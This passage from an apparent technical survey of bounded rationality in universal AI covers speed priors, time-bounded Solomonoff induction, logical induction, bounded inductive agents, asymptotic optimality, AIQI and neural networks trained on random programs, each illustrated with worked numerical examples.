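Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that a program's total contribution is $2^{-2\ell(p)}/t(p,x)$, up to a constant factor. Length therefore counts twice, because a longer program gets less time in each phase and also has less weight within it. They propose a variant that counts length once:

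$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\text{ prints }x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The table compares the two programs from the start of this section.

| Prior | 10 bits, $2^{40}$ steps | 30 bits, $2^{10}$ steps | Program with more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior $M$ | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-30}$ | the short one, by about a million |
| $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-50}$ | $2^{-40}$ | the fast one, by 1,024 |
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $2^{-60}$ | $2^{-70}$ | the short one, by 1,024 |

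Schmidhuber's Speed Prior gives the slow program more weight here. The fast program is 20 bits longer, which lowers its weight by a factor of $2^{40}$, while its shorter running time raises it by a factor of only $2^{30}$. If the slow program took $2^{60}$ steps, the fast one would have 1,024 times its weight.

Both priors give slow programs negligible weight in the long run. Filan and colleagues prove that under $S_{Kt}$, the strings that no program can print within $t$ steps have a combined probability of at most $1/t$. Also, if a 20-bit program prints the first $n$ symbols of a sequence in $n^2$ steps, the programs that need at least $n^3$ steps have a combined weight of at most $2^{20}/n$ times that program's weight. After a billion symbols, that factor is about a thousandth.

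### What speed priors can learn

Dominance holds only in a weaker form. If a program $p$ generates the data $x$, $S_{Kt}$ gives $x$ a probability of at least $2^{-\ell(p)}/t(p,x)$, a lower bound that falls as the running time grows. The total log loss is therefore at most $\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p,x)$. For a 100-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ symbols, this bound is about 140 bits over a million symbols, compared with 100 bits for the universal prior and about 240 for Schmidhuber's. On any sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time (fewer steps than some fixed power of $n$), the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to $\log n$ for both speed priors.

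For random sources, Filan and colleagues have a bound only for $S_{Kt}$. It applies if a program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time, up to a constant factor. Let each prediction have a loss between 0 and 1, and let $L_n$ be the total loss that a predictor who knows the source expects over $n$ predictions. The $S_{Kt}$ predictor expects to lose at most

$$2D_n+2\sqrt{L_nD_n}$$

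more than that, where $D_n$ grows no faster than a multiple of $\log n$. Take a coin that lands heads one time in ten. Over a million flips, someone who knows this always predicts tails and is wrong about 100,000 times. If $D_n$ is 100, the $S_{Kt}$ predictor should make at most about 6,500 further mistakes.

The proof doesn't work for Schmidhuber's prior because that prior penalizes program length twice. A program that prints random data has to contain the random bits, so it gets longer with every coin flip, and penalizing those bits a second time adds a penalty that grows in proportion to $n$. Filan and colleagues suspect that the bound is false for this prior but leave the question open.

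Both speed priors are computable, at least to any chosen relative accuracy, but the computation is slow.

| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Time for an arbitrary string | at most exponential in its length | at most doubly exponential |
| Time along a sequence that takes polynomial time to generate | polynomial | at most exponential |

The double charge makes $S_{\text{Fast}}$ faster to approximate than $S_{Kt}$. After $k$ phases of the search, the remaining programs can add at most $2^{-k}$ to $S_{\text{Fast}}$. For $S_{Kt}$ the bound is $2/(k+1)$, because there are so many long programs. Bringing the bound below a thousandth takes 10 phases and about 18,000 steps for $S_{\text{Fast}}$, but about 2,000 phases and more than $10^{605}$ steps for $S_{Kt}$.

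No polynomial-time program can approximate either prior closely on all strings, for much the same reason that no program computes the universal prior. If one could, a sequence in which every symbol differs from the approximation's prediction could be generated in polynomial time. The approximation should make few mistakes on such a sequence, but it would be wrong every time. Vladimir Vovk had avoided this problem in 1989 by fixing a polynomial time limit in advance. His mixture takes polynomial time to compute, but it learns only sources that fit within that limit.

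### Random programs with a time limit

A cut-off, like the one Legg and Veness applied to their environments, is a simpler way to restrict running time. In theoretical work, the usual version is the time-bounded universal distribution. Flip $t$ coins, run the universal machine on the result for $t$ steps, and take whatever it has printed:

$$Q^t(x)=\Pr_{r\in\{0,1\}^t}\big[U^t(r)=x\big].$$

$Q^t$ gives no weight to programs that are too slow and does not weight the rest by running time. It dominates any source with a $d$-bit program that runs well within the limit, so not knowing such a source adds about $d$ bits of loss in total, as under the universal prior. Sampling from $Q^t$ is also quick, since it takes $t$ flips and $t$ steps.

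Prediction is harder because it needs a sample that agrees with the data so far. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long output that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose the generator and a 200-bit seed together take up 1,000 bits, and the generator quickly prints a million bits. An ideal predictor based on $Q^t$ loses at most about 1,000 bits on this output, so it soon predicts nearly every symbol. An efficient predictor can't do noticeably better than guessing, because its success would be such a test. Trying every seed would take more than $10^{60}$ attempts.

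This is consistent with the polynomial time in the table for Schmidhuber's prior. That result applies here because the generator is fast, but it treats the program as fixed. The running time contains a factor of about $2^{2\ell(p)}$, which is $2^{2000}$ for a 1,000-bit program.

### Universal extrapolation and one-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, so a single one-way function is enough to make prediction under $Q^t$ hard. In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Levin suggested the converse, that if there are no one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can predict the next symbols under $Q^t$. They called this universal extrapolation but published no details. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) gave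 a formal definition of universal extrapolation and two proofs of the claim.

1. Take the function that runs the universal machine on $t$ coin flips for $t$ steps and returns the first $n$ symbols. It is easy to compute.
2. Without one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can invert it on typical outputs. By a result of Impagliazzo and Michael Luby, the algorithm can even choose almost uniformly among all the inputs that give a particular output.
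3. Give the algorithm the data seen so far. It returns a random program that reproduces them, and shorter programs come up more often, in the right proportion.
4. Run this program further and use its next symbols as the prediction.

The inversion is reliable only for typical outputs, so the guarantee has to say how typical the data are. Hirahara and Nanashima use computational depth, the number of extra bits that the time limit adds to the cost of a string:

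$$cd^t(x)=-\log_2 Q^t(x)-K(x).$$

A million ones have little depth because a short program prints them quickly, and so do a million coin flips, because no program compresses them, however long it runs. Now suppose a 30-bit program prints a string after $10^{50}$ steps, while random programs print it within $t$ steps with probability only $2^{-1000}$. The string's depth is then at least 970 bits. The quantity $2^{-cd^t(x)}$ is roughly the probability that a random program that prints $x$ does so within $t$ steps.

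The algorithm's running time is polynomial in $t$, in the desired accuracy and in $2^{cd^t(x)}$. Each extra bit of depth multiplies the time by a constant, and on the deepest data the method is no better than brute force. However, an efficient process rarely produces deep data. The probability that its output has a depth of more than $k$ bits is at most about $t\cdot2^{-k}$, up to a constant. For $t=2^{30}$ and $k=50$, $t\cdot2^{-k}$ is about one in a million.

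Data with little depth can still be hard to predict. The output of the generator above has little depth because the generator's program is short and fast, but the output is unpredictable if the generator is secure. The efficient algorithm exists only if there are no one-way functions, and modern cryptography relies on their existence.

### Predicting every efficient source

Even without one-way functions, the 2023 algorithm is efficient only for typical sources. A particular source might contain a table of 10,000 bits that took an enormous computation to produce. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) covers such sources too, but it needs the stronger assumption that an efficient algorithm can estimate $K^t(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps. For every string, the estimate must lie between $K(x)$ and a little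 more than $K^t(x)$.

Under this assumption, a single algorithm can predict any source that has an $s$-bit program and runs in time $t$. Its predictions are within $\varepsilon$ of the true probabilities at all but a fraction $\delta$ of positions. One version needs a number of symbols proportional to $s/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$, but its running time is $t$ raised to a power proportional to $1/\delta$. Another runs in time polynomial in $t$ and needs roughly $sn^2/(\varepsilon^6\delta^5)$ symbols of $n$ bits each. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, the symbol counts are $1{,}000s$ and $10^{11}sn^2$, ignoring constant factors.

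The main idea is to divide the past into blocks and give random programs all the earlier blocks as input, so that they have to reproduce only the current one. If the current block has 10 bits, roughly one attempt in a thousand succeeds, so trial and error is enough. Longer blocks bring back the problem of depth, but Hirahara and Nanashima prove that the total depth is spread over the blocks. For 10,000 bits of depth and 1,000 blocks, the average is 10 bits per block, plus a term that grows with $\log t$.

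They also show, without any assumption, that an efficient predictor of single bits to a fixed accuracy exists if and only if an efficient method can compress the sequence block by block, using the earlier blocks, to nearly the shortest average length. They describe a family of algorithms that succeeds whenever any efficient algorithm does, but concede that the hidden constant may make these algorithms too slow in practice.

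It is not known whether the 2025 assumption is strictly stronger than the absence of one-way functions. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) place the assumption between Heuristica and Pessiland, two of the "worlds" that Impagliazzo described in 1995. In Heuristica, some NP problems (those whose solutions are quick to check) are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on typical inputs. In Pessiland, some NP problems are hard even on typical inputs, but there are no one-way functions.

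If we live in Heuristica, an efficient algorithm can estimate time-bounded complexity, which makes universal prediction possible. Goldberg and colleagues show that universal prediction would in turn make several standard forms of learning possible. The weakest of these is predicting the values of a randomly chosen rule slightly better than by guessing, and even that would rule out one-way functions. If one-way functions existed, a cryptographer could use a secret key to choose a rule whose values look random, and any learner with a small advantage would break the cipher. Secure cryptography is therefore incompatible with each of these forms of learning if they must work for every small circuit. Narrower classes of rules may still be learnable.

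### Kosoy's frugal prior

An agent also has to choose actions, and good predictions don't make planning easy. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, describes the search for a "frugal universal prior" with these properties:

- It gives simpler hypotheses more weight.
- It is rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world.
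- For each hypothesis, an agent can find a nearly optimal policy in a feasible amount of time.
- If no mistake is irreversible, a feasible algorithm can learn to act well under whichever hypothesis is true, and the rewards it loses along the way stay within a good bound.

Kosoy objects that speed priors typically produce agents that are computable but still far too slow. She suspects that an added time limit has too little to do with how a programming language builds complicated hypotheses out of simple ones. Learning theorists have feasible methods for environments with few states, but 20 objects with 10 states each have $10^{20}$ joint states. These methods also usually ignore simplicity and require every action to be reversible. If some actions are irreversible, even approximating the best policy can be NP-hard with only a few deterministic hypotheses. Kosoy would therefore like a new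 language for hypotheses in which planning takes time polynomial in the length of the description. Such a language might build environments from separate parts or from processes on different timescales.

She at first ruled out a Solomonoff prior with a simple time limit, since inference under it is NP-hard, in part because of pseudorandom sequences. She reconsidered after comparing these sequences with a game in which an agent enters an $n$-bit password, gets a reward only if every bit is right, and otherwise starts again. The rules and the password take only about $n$ bits to describe, but any agent needs on the order of $2^n$ attempts, however much it can compute, so no sensible guarantee can require faster learning. A pseudorandom seed is likewise an unstructured string that the predictor has to guess, so a guarantee that allows exponential time for passwords could allow the same for seeds.

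Kosoy now conjectures that efficient learning under a time-limited Solomonoff prior might be possible, with a penalty that is exponential only in the structureless part of a hypothesis. As evidence, she notes that estimating time-bounded complexity is easy on average if there are no one-way functions, which suggests that pseudorandomness may be the only obstacle. She calls the conjecture bold and admits that a result about averages is much weaker evidence. The conjecture also needs a way to separate structure from noise under a time limit, which she leaves undefined. Hirahara and Nanashima's 2025 theorem goes beyond averages, but only under an assumption that may be stronger than the absence of one-way functions, so it doesn't establish that pseudorandomness is the only obstacle.

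### Reusing earlier computation

Priors that penalize computation time normally count the time a hypothesis takes to compute from scratch. An agent that keeps the results of earlier computation may be able to use a slow hypothesis with little further computation. Sunehag (2026) studies this effect in *From Grind to Grasp* and calls such stored results work-reducing information. Examples include a chess endgame table, which lists the outcomes of positions with few pieces left, and Hashlife, a program for the Game of Life that stores blocks of cells with their later states so it doesn't have to simulate the same block twice.

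A conditional version of Levin's measure, $Kt(x\mid y)$, can express the saving by letting the program read a string $y$ that is already in memory. Suppose the program that attains $Kt(x)$ has 20 bits and takes $2^{40}$ steps, so $Kt(x)=60$. With a suitable table in memory, a 25-bit program might need only $2^{10}$ steps, which gives $Kt(x\mid y)=35$. But the agent still has to build the table. If a table takes $10^{12}$ steps to build and each use saves $10^9$, the steps saved equal the steps spent building it after 1,000 uses, or later if storing it also takes work. Sunehag argues that for an agent with limited computation, the value of such a resource depends on what it helps the agent achieve in later tasks.

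He defines a system's grasp as the performance it can reach at each budget of work, given a fixed amount of outside information. The information is fixed because a hint can replace a long calculation. One system dominates another if it can reach every level of performance the other can, using no more work for each. Often neither system dominates. For example, one chess engine may play better with little computation and another with a lot. Bounded optimality instead compares programs at a single budget, but that budget can cover a whole lifetime of tasks. A program that builds a table early then gets credit for the work it saves later.

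### Whether the charge is neutral

An agent may use a prior as its own beliefs, and a designer may use one to weight environments when scoring programs. Penalizing computation time in an agent's beliefs is a practical compromise, because the agent gains little from hypotheses it can't run. The penalty is harder to justify in the designer's score, because the candidates already include only programs that the machine can run, and a program that answers late already loses reward. Penalizing the environments as well means assuming that situations that take a lot of computation to produce are less likely or matter less.

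Changing the prior can change which agent program is best. Suppose the two programs from the start of this section are environments, and one agent program earns 1 in the short, slow environment and 0 in the long, fast one, while another does the reverse. On the same machine, the first agent scores about a million times as much as the second under the universal prior, but only about a thousandth as much under $S_{Kt}$.

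A bounded program can often do well in an environment it can't simulate, because the best action can be obvious even when the environment performs an enormous computation. For example, people who see dark clouds can decide to take an umbrella without simulating the atmosphere.

A better defence is that the process that generates the world may itself have limited resources, which would make environments that need little computation more likely. But then the relevant limit is the world's, not the agent's. If a designer sets $t$ in $Q^t$ to the agent's own computation limit, the prior may give no weight to an opponent with a much faster computer. $S_{Kt}$ is milder, since an environment that takes a million times longer to compute loses only about 20 bits. Kosoy points out a similar difficulty with beliefs. An agent that considers only hypotheses it has the resources to simulate can no longer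 assume that the true environment is among them, and the usual learning guarantees depend on that assumption.

Penalizing computation time also makes the choice of universal machine more important. Switching machines changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but it can change running times by much more. If the new machine needs the square of the original time, a program that took $2^{40}$ steps now takes $2^{80}$, and $S_{Kt}$ reduces its weight by a further factor of about a trillion. The reduction is larger for slower programs, so no constant bounds it. A designer who uses such a prior as the reference must therefore specify how long each operation takes on the reference machine, as well as the language used to measure program length.

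## Approaching bounded optimality by learning

Much of the difficulty in the previous sections comes from having to find the best program before the agent starts. A designer can instead start with a modest program that learns, and require that it eventually do as well as any program in some class, such as those that run within a given time. The designer then needs to know less about the environment in advance, but the agent will make mistakes while it learns, including some that can't be undone.

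### Learning the parts of a program

Russell and Subramanian show how this could work for their mail sorter. The designer knows the possible run times and the pattern of deadlines, but has to learn the decision rules and their qualities from a record of past letters. For each run time, a learning algorithm picks a rule from a finite language of rules and estimates how often it is right. The designer then uses the same table as before to arrange the learned rules.

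The learning is "agnostic", so the language need not contain a rule that reads every zipcode correctly. The algorithm only has to come close to the best rule available. Let $\epsilon$ be the most by which a learned rule can fall short of the best rule with the same run time, and $\epsilon_q$ the largest error in the estimate of a rule's quality. With high probability, the learned program scores at most $\epsilon+2\epsilon_q$ less than the best program.

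Replacing each rule in the best sequence with its learned counterpart lowers the score by at most $\epsilon$. The table may then give another sequence a higher estimated score, but each of the two estimates is off by at most $\epsilon_q$, so choosing that sequence lowers the score by at most another $2\epsilon_q$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and $\epsilon_q$ is 0.01, the learned sorter scores within 0.04 of the best one.

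The designer can work out in advance how much data this takes. By a standard statistical bound, about 38,000 letters are enough to estimate one rule's quality to within 0.01, with a one in 1,000 chance of failure. The guarantee depends on each letter being a separate episode, so that misreading one does not affect the next. It also requires a language of rules for which a suitable learning algorithm exists. Russell and Subramanian leave the learning of run times and deadlines to later work.

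More data would not remove the need for a search. The 8-megabyte computer has up to $2^{2^{26}}$ possible programs. The number of letters needed to compare them grows only with the logarithm of the number of programs, so about 230 billion letters would be enough to estimate all their scores to within 0.01 at once. But we would have to run every program on those letters. The theories below avoid this by having the agent consider more and more candidates over time, but in exchange most of them no longer set a fixed deadline for success.

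### Logical induction

An agent with limited time can be uncertain about things that already follow from what it knows, such as the output of a long computation. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities at each time step, while a separate process slowly produces proofs.

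Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the algorithm will buy or sell shares at its current price. A price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50 per cent. A trader is a program that runs in polynomial time and decides each day what to buy and sell. The criterion is roughly that no trader with finite risk tolerance, meaning a limit on what it could lose, can earn unlimited profits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) also states it this way. A market that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor.

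One can derive many properties of a logical inductor by imagining a trader who would profit if the property failed.

- **Implication.** Suppose one statement implies another, but the market persistently prices the first at 60 cents and the second at 50. A trader can sell the first, buy the second and keep at least 10 cents whatever the truth is. In the limit, therefore, the first price can't be higher.
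- **Statements without proofs yet.** Suppose a sequence of programs all print 0, but the $n$-th takes $2^n$ days to run. If the market kept pricing "the $n$-th program prints 0" at 60 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for it to pay off and buy another, without end. The price on day $n$ has to approach a dollar, long before the $n$-th program finishes.
- **Unpredictable facts.** If no efficient trader can predict a sequence of remote binary digits of π, the price of "this digit is 1" has to approach 50 cents. At 70 cents, a trader who always sold would gain 20 cents a share on average.
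- **Its own later prices.** If the market is confident that a share will cost at least 70 cents next month, it can't keep selling such shares for 50 cents today. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones.

A market can even price statements about its own current prices. Suppose a statement is true exactly if its price on day $n$ is below 50 cents. If the price is 30 cents, the statement is true and buyers gain 70 cents; if it is 70 cents, the statement is false and sellers gain 70 cents. The price must therefore approach 50 cents as $n$ increases. This works only because the full definition requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. Otherwise a trader could check which side of 50 cents the price was on and profit every day.

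Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's limiting beliefs dominate Solomonoff's universal prior but are not dominated by it. In this sense the inductor learns from observations at least as well as Solomonoff's method and also learns about mathematics. But the inductor doesn't hold these limiting beliefs on any particular day.

Only the traders have to be fast. Each day, the published algorithm takes more traders into account and searches for prices at which their combined orders can't gain much. It is computable but far too slow to use. The criterion also sets no limit on how long prices can take to become sensible. Replacing the first million days of prices with random numbers would change each trader's profit by only a finite amount, so the market would still be a logical inductor.

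### Bounded inductive rationality

An agent with good probabilities still needs a way to choose actions. It could try to maximise expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities, but *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that this fails because it requires beliefs about what would happen if the agent did something it is not going to do. The paper's theory instead compares only the rewards that an agent actually receives.

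One of their examples is a choice between a guaranteed 0.6 and a bet that pays the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of π. A perfectly rational agent would compute the digit and take the bet if it is 1. No real agent can do that, and if the digit is as unpredictable as a coin flip, the bet is worth 0.5 and the agent should take the 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think any theory could make an agent get this right the first time, so they require only that it learn to do so over a long sequence of such choices.

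In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. A hypothesis also recommends an option and promises a reward. The class of hypotheses can be anything the designer likes, such as all programs within a time limit or all 8-megabyte programs. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average.
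- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent has good reason to reject it. The agent must have tested the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some set of rounds $M$, and the hypothesis's record on those tests, $\sum_{t\in M}(r_t-h_t)$, must fall without limit. Here $r_t$ is the reward and $h_t$ is the promise.

Suppose the agent faces the same kind of choice in every round, with a new digit each time. One hypothesis recommends the certain option and promises 0.6. That option always yields 0.6, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero, and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate is always at least 0.6. Its estimates can't be too high on average, so it must earn at least 0.6 on average. Bets on unpredictable digits earn only 0.5 on average, so the fraction of rounds in which the agent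 takes them must tend to zero.

Another hypothesis might recommend the bet and promise 0.9. It falls short by about 0.4 per test, so after 100 tests its record is about −40 and the agent is justified in ignoring it. If the certain option gave 0.4 instead of 0.6, a hypothesis that recommended the bet and promised 0.49 would deliver more than it promised on average, and the agent would learn to bet.

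Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much go broke. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which adds up to infinity over time, so that a run of bad luck can't exclude it for good. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so that in the long run the agent doesn't overestimate its rewards on average.

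The auction takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses do. If they run in time proportional to $g(t)$ in round $t$, the agent needs $g(t)$ multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. The extra factor is necessary because, if the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis but could never test it, because testing means following the recommendation. A version of this argument also defeats every computable predictor.

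The theorems about these agents cover three kinds of situation. If some option has a guaranteed payoff that an efficient program can identify, the agent earns at least that much on average. If an option's payoffs look random to any efficient program, the agent earns at least their mean. And if two such agents play a game repeatedly, each earns at least what it could have secured with a fixed move against the worst opponent. Almost any outcome that gives both agents this minimum is possible. Some pairs of agents learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma even though each considers only the current round, but the theorem doesn't determine which pairs will.

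The theory also handles offers whose payoffs depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that chose deterministically and knew the value of both options would always prefer the option it didn't pick, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent finds that the second option pays 0 whenever it tries it, and learns to take the 0.5.

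Oesterheld and colleagues compare their theory with bounded optimality. Their agents are much easier to design, but behave reasonably only in the limit, which can take very long to approach. One allowance they suggest gives hypothesis $i$ an amount $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends an option that always yields a reward of 0.5, hypothesis 10 recommends one that always yields 0.6, and the others are useless. Hypothesis 10 can't win the auction until its allowances add up to more than 0.5, which takes about $3\times10^{21}$ rounds. With an allowance of $1/(\sqrt{n}\,i^2)$, which satisfies the theory equally well, it would take about 660.

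### Agents that stop exploring

Oesterheld and colleagues consider only the reward in the current round. If an action can affect later rewards, we need a standard that looks ahead. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two. Let $V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ be the discounted future reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ after the history $h_t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ be the most that any agent could get from there. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class,

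$$V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\to0,$$

and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap up to time $t$ tends to 0. Under the weak standard, an agent can go on making serious mistakes forever, provided that they become rare enough.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in the class of all computable environments. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior meets it, because such an agent eventually stops exploring.

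For example, suppose going up always gives a reward of 0.5, and going down gives 0, except that in some environments 29 steps down in a row unlock a reward of 1 forever. Each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, so the next 29 steps have about a quarter of the total weight. If AIXI assigns the hidden reward a probability of 1 per cent, trying for it is worth about 0.38, while going up is worth about 0.5. AIXI therefore goes up, learns nothing about the hidden reward, and faces the same calculation at the next step. It would try for the hidden reward only if the probability were above about 34 per cent.

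No agent meets the strong standard in all deterministic computable environments, at least if the discounting is computable. Lattimore and Hutter prove this with the same two actions. In the environment where going down is never worthwhile, a strongly optimal agent must eventually give up long runs of going down. But another environment looks the same until then and only afterwards starts to reward such a run. The agent never discovers this, so it gets at most 0.5 where at least 0.75 is available.

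The weak standard is achievable with ordinary geometric discounting, in which each step counts a fixed fraction of the one before. Lattimore and Hutter's agent usually does whatever is best in the first environment on its list that fits its history. At step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it starts a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log t$ steps. In the first million steps it starts about 14 bursts, which total only around 100 steps. The bursts have to get longer because a discovery may require many correct actions in a row.

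This agent is incomputable, and no deterministic program could replace it, for the same reason that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with access to random numbers could succeed. They also showed that some agents that plan further ahead as they get older cannot meet even the weak standard, because exploring for long enough would lose them too much reward.

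The proof is of little use to an agent with a finite lifetime. For the discount above and a gap of 0.1, it relies on bursts of nearly 370 steps, which the agent doesn't make until after about $10^{159}$ steps. Even then, the agent has to choose the right actions by chance. It may learn much sooner in an easy environment, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

### A universal agent without a world model

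Like AIXI, Lattimore and Hutter's agent predicts what the environment will do and then plans. Much practical reinforcement learning is instead model-free, meaning the agent learns directly how much reward its actions tend to bring. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which they say is the first model-free agent proven to be near-optimal in general environments.

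For each available action, AIQI predicts the total reward over the next $H$ steps. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except that with a small fixed probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random. The predictions come from a Bayesian mixture like Solomonoff's, but over hypotheses about the agent's future reward. The total reward over $H$ steps can't be observed until those steps are over, so Kim and Lee use several predictors in rotation, spaced so that the result of each one's last prediction is available by its next turn.

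They prove that, with suitable settings, the gap between AIQI and the best possible agent eventually stays at or below any chosen $\varepsilon$, with probability 1. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because an agent only has to stop exploring if its gap must shrink to zero. If a permanent gap of $\varepsilon$ is allowed, it can explore at a fixed rate forever. AIQI also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the highest expected reward under the mixture of environments, which is AIXI's own standard.

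For a gap of 0.1 and the same discount of 0.99, the theorem requires AIQI to look 917 steps ahead and to explore at most once in 10,000 steps. Its chance of finding the run of 29 downs by random exploration alone would be below one in $10^{124}$ on any one attempt. The guarantee again holds only in the limit.

It also depends on a grain of truth. The mixture has to give positive weight to the true distribution of AIQI's future rewards. That distribution depends on how AIQI will act, which depends on the mixture. Reflective oracles make this possible, but then AIQI is not an ordinary program. (With added exploration, the same method of proof also works for Self-AIXI, an agent discussed in a later section.)

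Model-free learning also has a weakness when the data come from another agent's behaviour. In Kim and Lee's example, the reward for an episode is 1 if the agent chooses action 1 at every step, 0 if it starts with action 1 and then deviates, and a small amount, say 0.2, if it starts with any other action. The agent that produced the data often started with action 1 but completed the sequence only one time in ten. AIQI learns that starting with action 1 gives an average reward of 0.1, so it avoids doing so. AIXI would do well because it learns the rules of the environment, which don't depend on which agent produced the data.

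### Traps

Exploration can also correct the dogmatic AIXI described earlier, which never goes right because it expects permanent ruin. But if that belief is true, going right once will ruin the agent permanently.

Under asymptotic optimality, this is not a failure. Both of Lattimore and Hutter's definitions compare the agent with the best any agent could do *from its current history*. They note that an agent that walks into a "hell" it can't leave counts as optimal from then on, because no other agent could do better there. They think this is probably unavoidable for learning in general environments.

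Suppose AIQI has two buttons, one that gives a reward of 0.5 and one that ends all rewards forever. With the settings above, random exploration makes it press the fatal button about once in 20,000 steps. The probability that it has done so within 100,000 steps is more than 99 per cent, and once it has, its gap is exactly zero. The tests in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory carry a similar risk, since their agent has to follow a hypothesis's advice, however dangerous, if the hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects.

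A program's score under bounded optimality includes everything it loses in a trap, whereas asymptotic optimality ignores such losses, so an agent can have either kind of optimality without the other. The best bounded program may well never press the second button, depending on how much weight the reference prior gives to environments where the button is fatal compared with those where it gives a reward of 1. The agent can't safely learn whether to press the button, because it can press it only once.

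### Networks trained on random programs

An agent can do some of its learning before its mistakes have consequences. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the output of randomly generated programs. They hoped the networks would learn a general strategy for finding patterns and could apply it to a new sequence without further training.

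1. Generate a random program of at most $L$ bits for a universal machine.
2. Run it for at most $s$ steps, or until it has printed $n$ symbols.
3. Train the network to predict each symbol from the ones before it, and penalise it by log loss.
4. Repeat with new programs.

A network with the lowest possible average loss would make the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture over all these programs, weighted by how often each comes up. As the limits increase, the mixture approaches Solomonoff's prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions behind this convergence unrealistic, because the network would have to be able to represent the mixture and training would have to find it.

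Most random programs are dull, so they also sampled from a distribution that produced 137 times as many "interesting" ones. They proved that, under mild conditions, the resulting prior is still universal. It is equivalent to feeding coin flips to a different universal machine, so choosing a training distribution also means choosing a machine.

They tested two common kinds of network: LSTMs, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running memory, and Transformers, the design behind today's language models. The clearest results came from a simpler data source, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of recent symbols and an efficient method computes the exact Bayesian predictions. On 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, the largest LSTM and the largest Transformer matched this method, and the LSTMs also did well on sequences four times as long. On the data from universal machines,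 larger networks did better, and large Transformers transferred some of what they learned to other tasks.

This is good evidence that training can produce Bayesian prediction where an efficient exact method exists, but much weaker evidence about Solomonoff's prior. Computing the exact mixture for the universal data would require running every program up to the length limit, so we have no practical way to check how close the networks came to it. The previous section explained that if one-way functions exist, no efficient predictor can come close to the exact mixture on all such data.

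In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) analyze the prediction error of a network that is only close to the ideal. Let $\eta$ be the network's total extra log loss, in bits, compared with the exact mixture and averaged over sequences from the mixture. They measure prediction error as the sum of squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities. Averaged over environments according to the prior, the extra error is at most a constant multiple of $\eta$. In a single environment $\mu$, it can be as large as about $\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$.

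The paper shows that this can happen by taking a sequence whose opening symbols have a very low probability $q$ under the mixture, then replacing the next $N$ predictions after that opening with coin flips. This adds at most $qN$ bits of loss on average, because the opening is so rare. If $q=2^{-30}$ and $\eta=0.001$, $N$ can be more than a million. In an environment that always produces this sequence, the extra error is over 500,000, while the exact mixture's total error would be at most a few dozen.

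These bounds apply to a network as it is at the end of training, unlike the theorems about limits. A network trained on a finite set may give zero probability to something it hasn't seen, which makes $\eta$ infinite. Li and Teng use a weaker measure of closeness for that case. The bounds also suit bounded optimality, in which a program's score is its average over environments. By that standard, a small $\eta$ is enough for prediction, even if the network fails badly in some rare environment. The theorems don't cover agents, whose mistakes can change what they see next.

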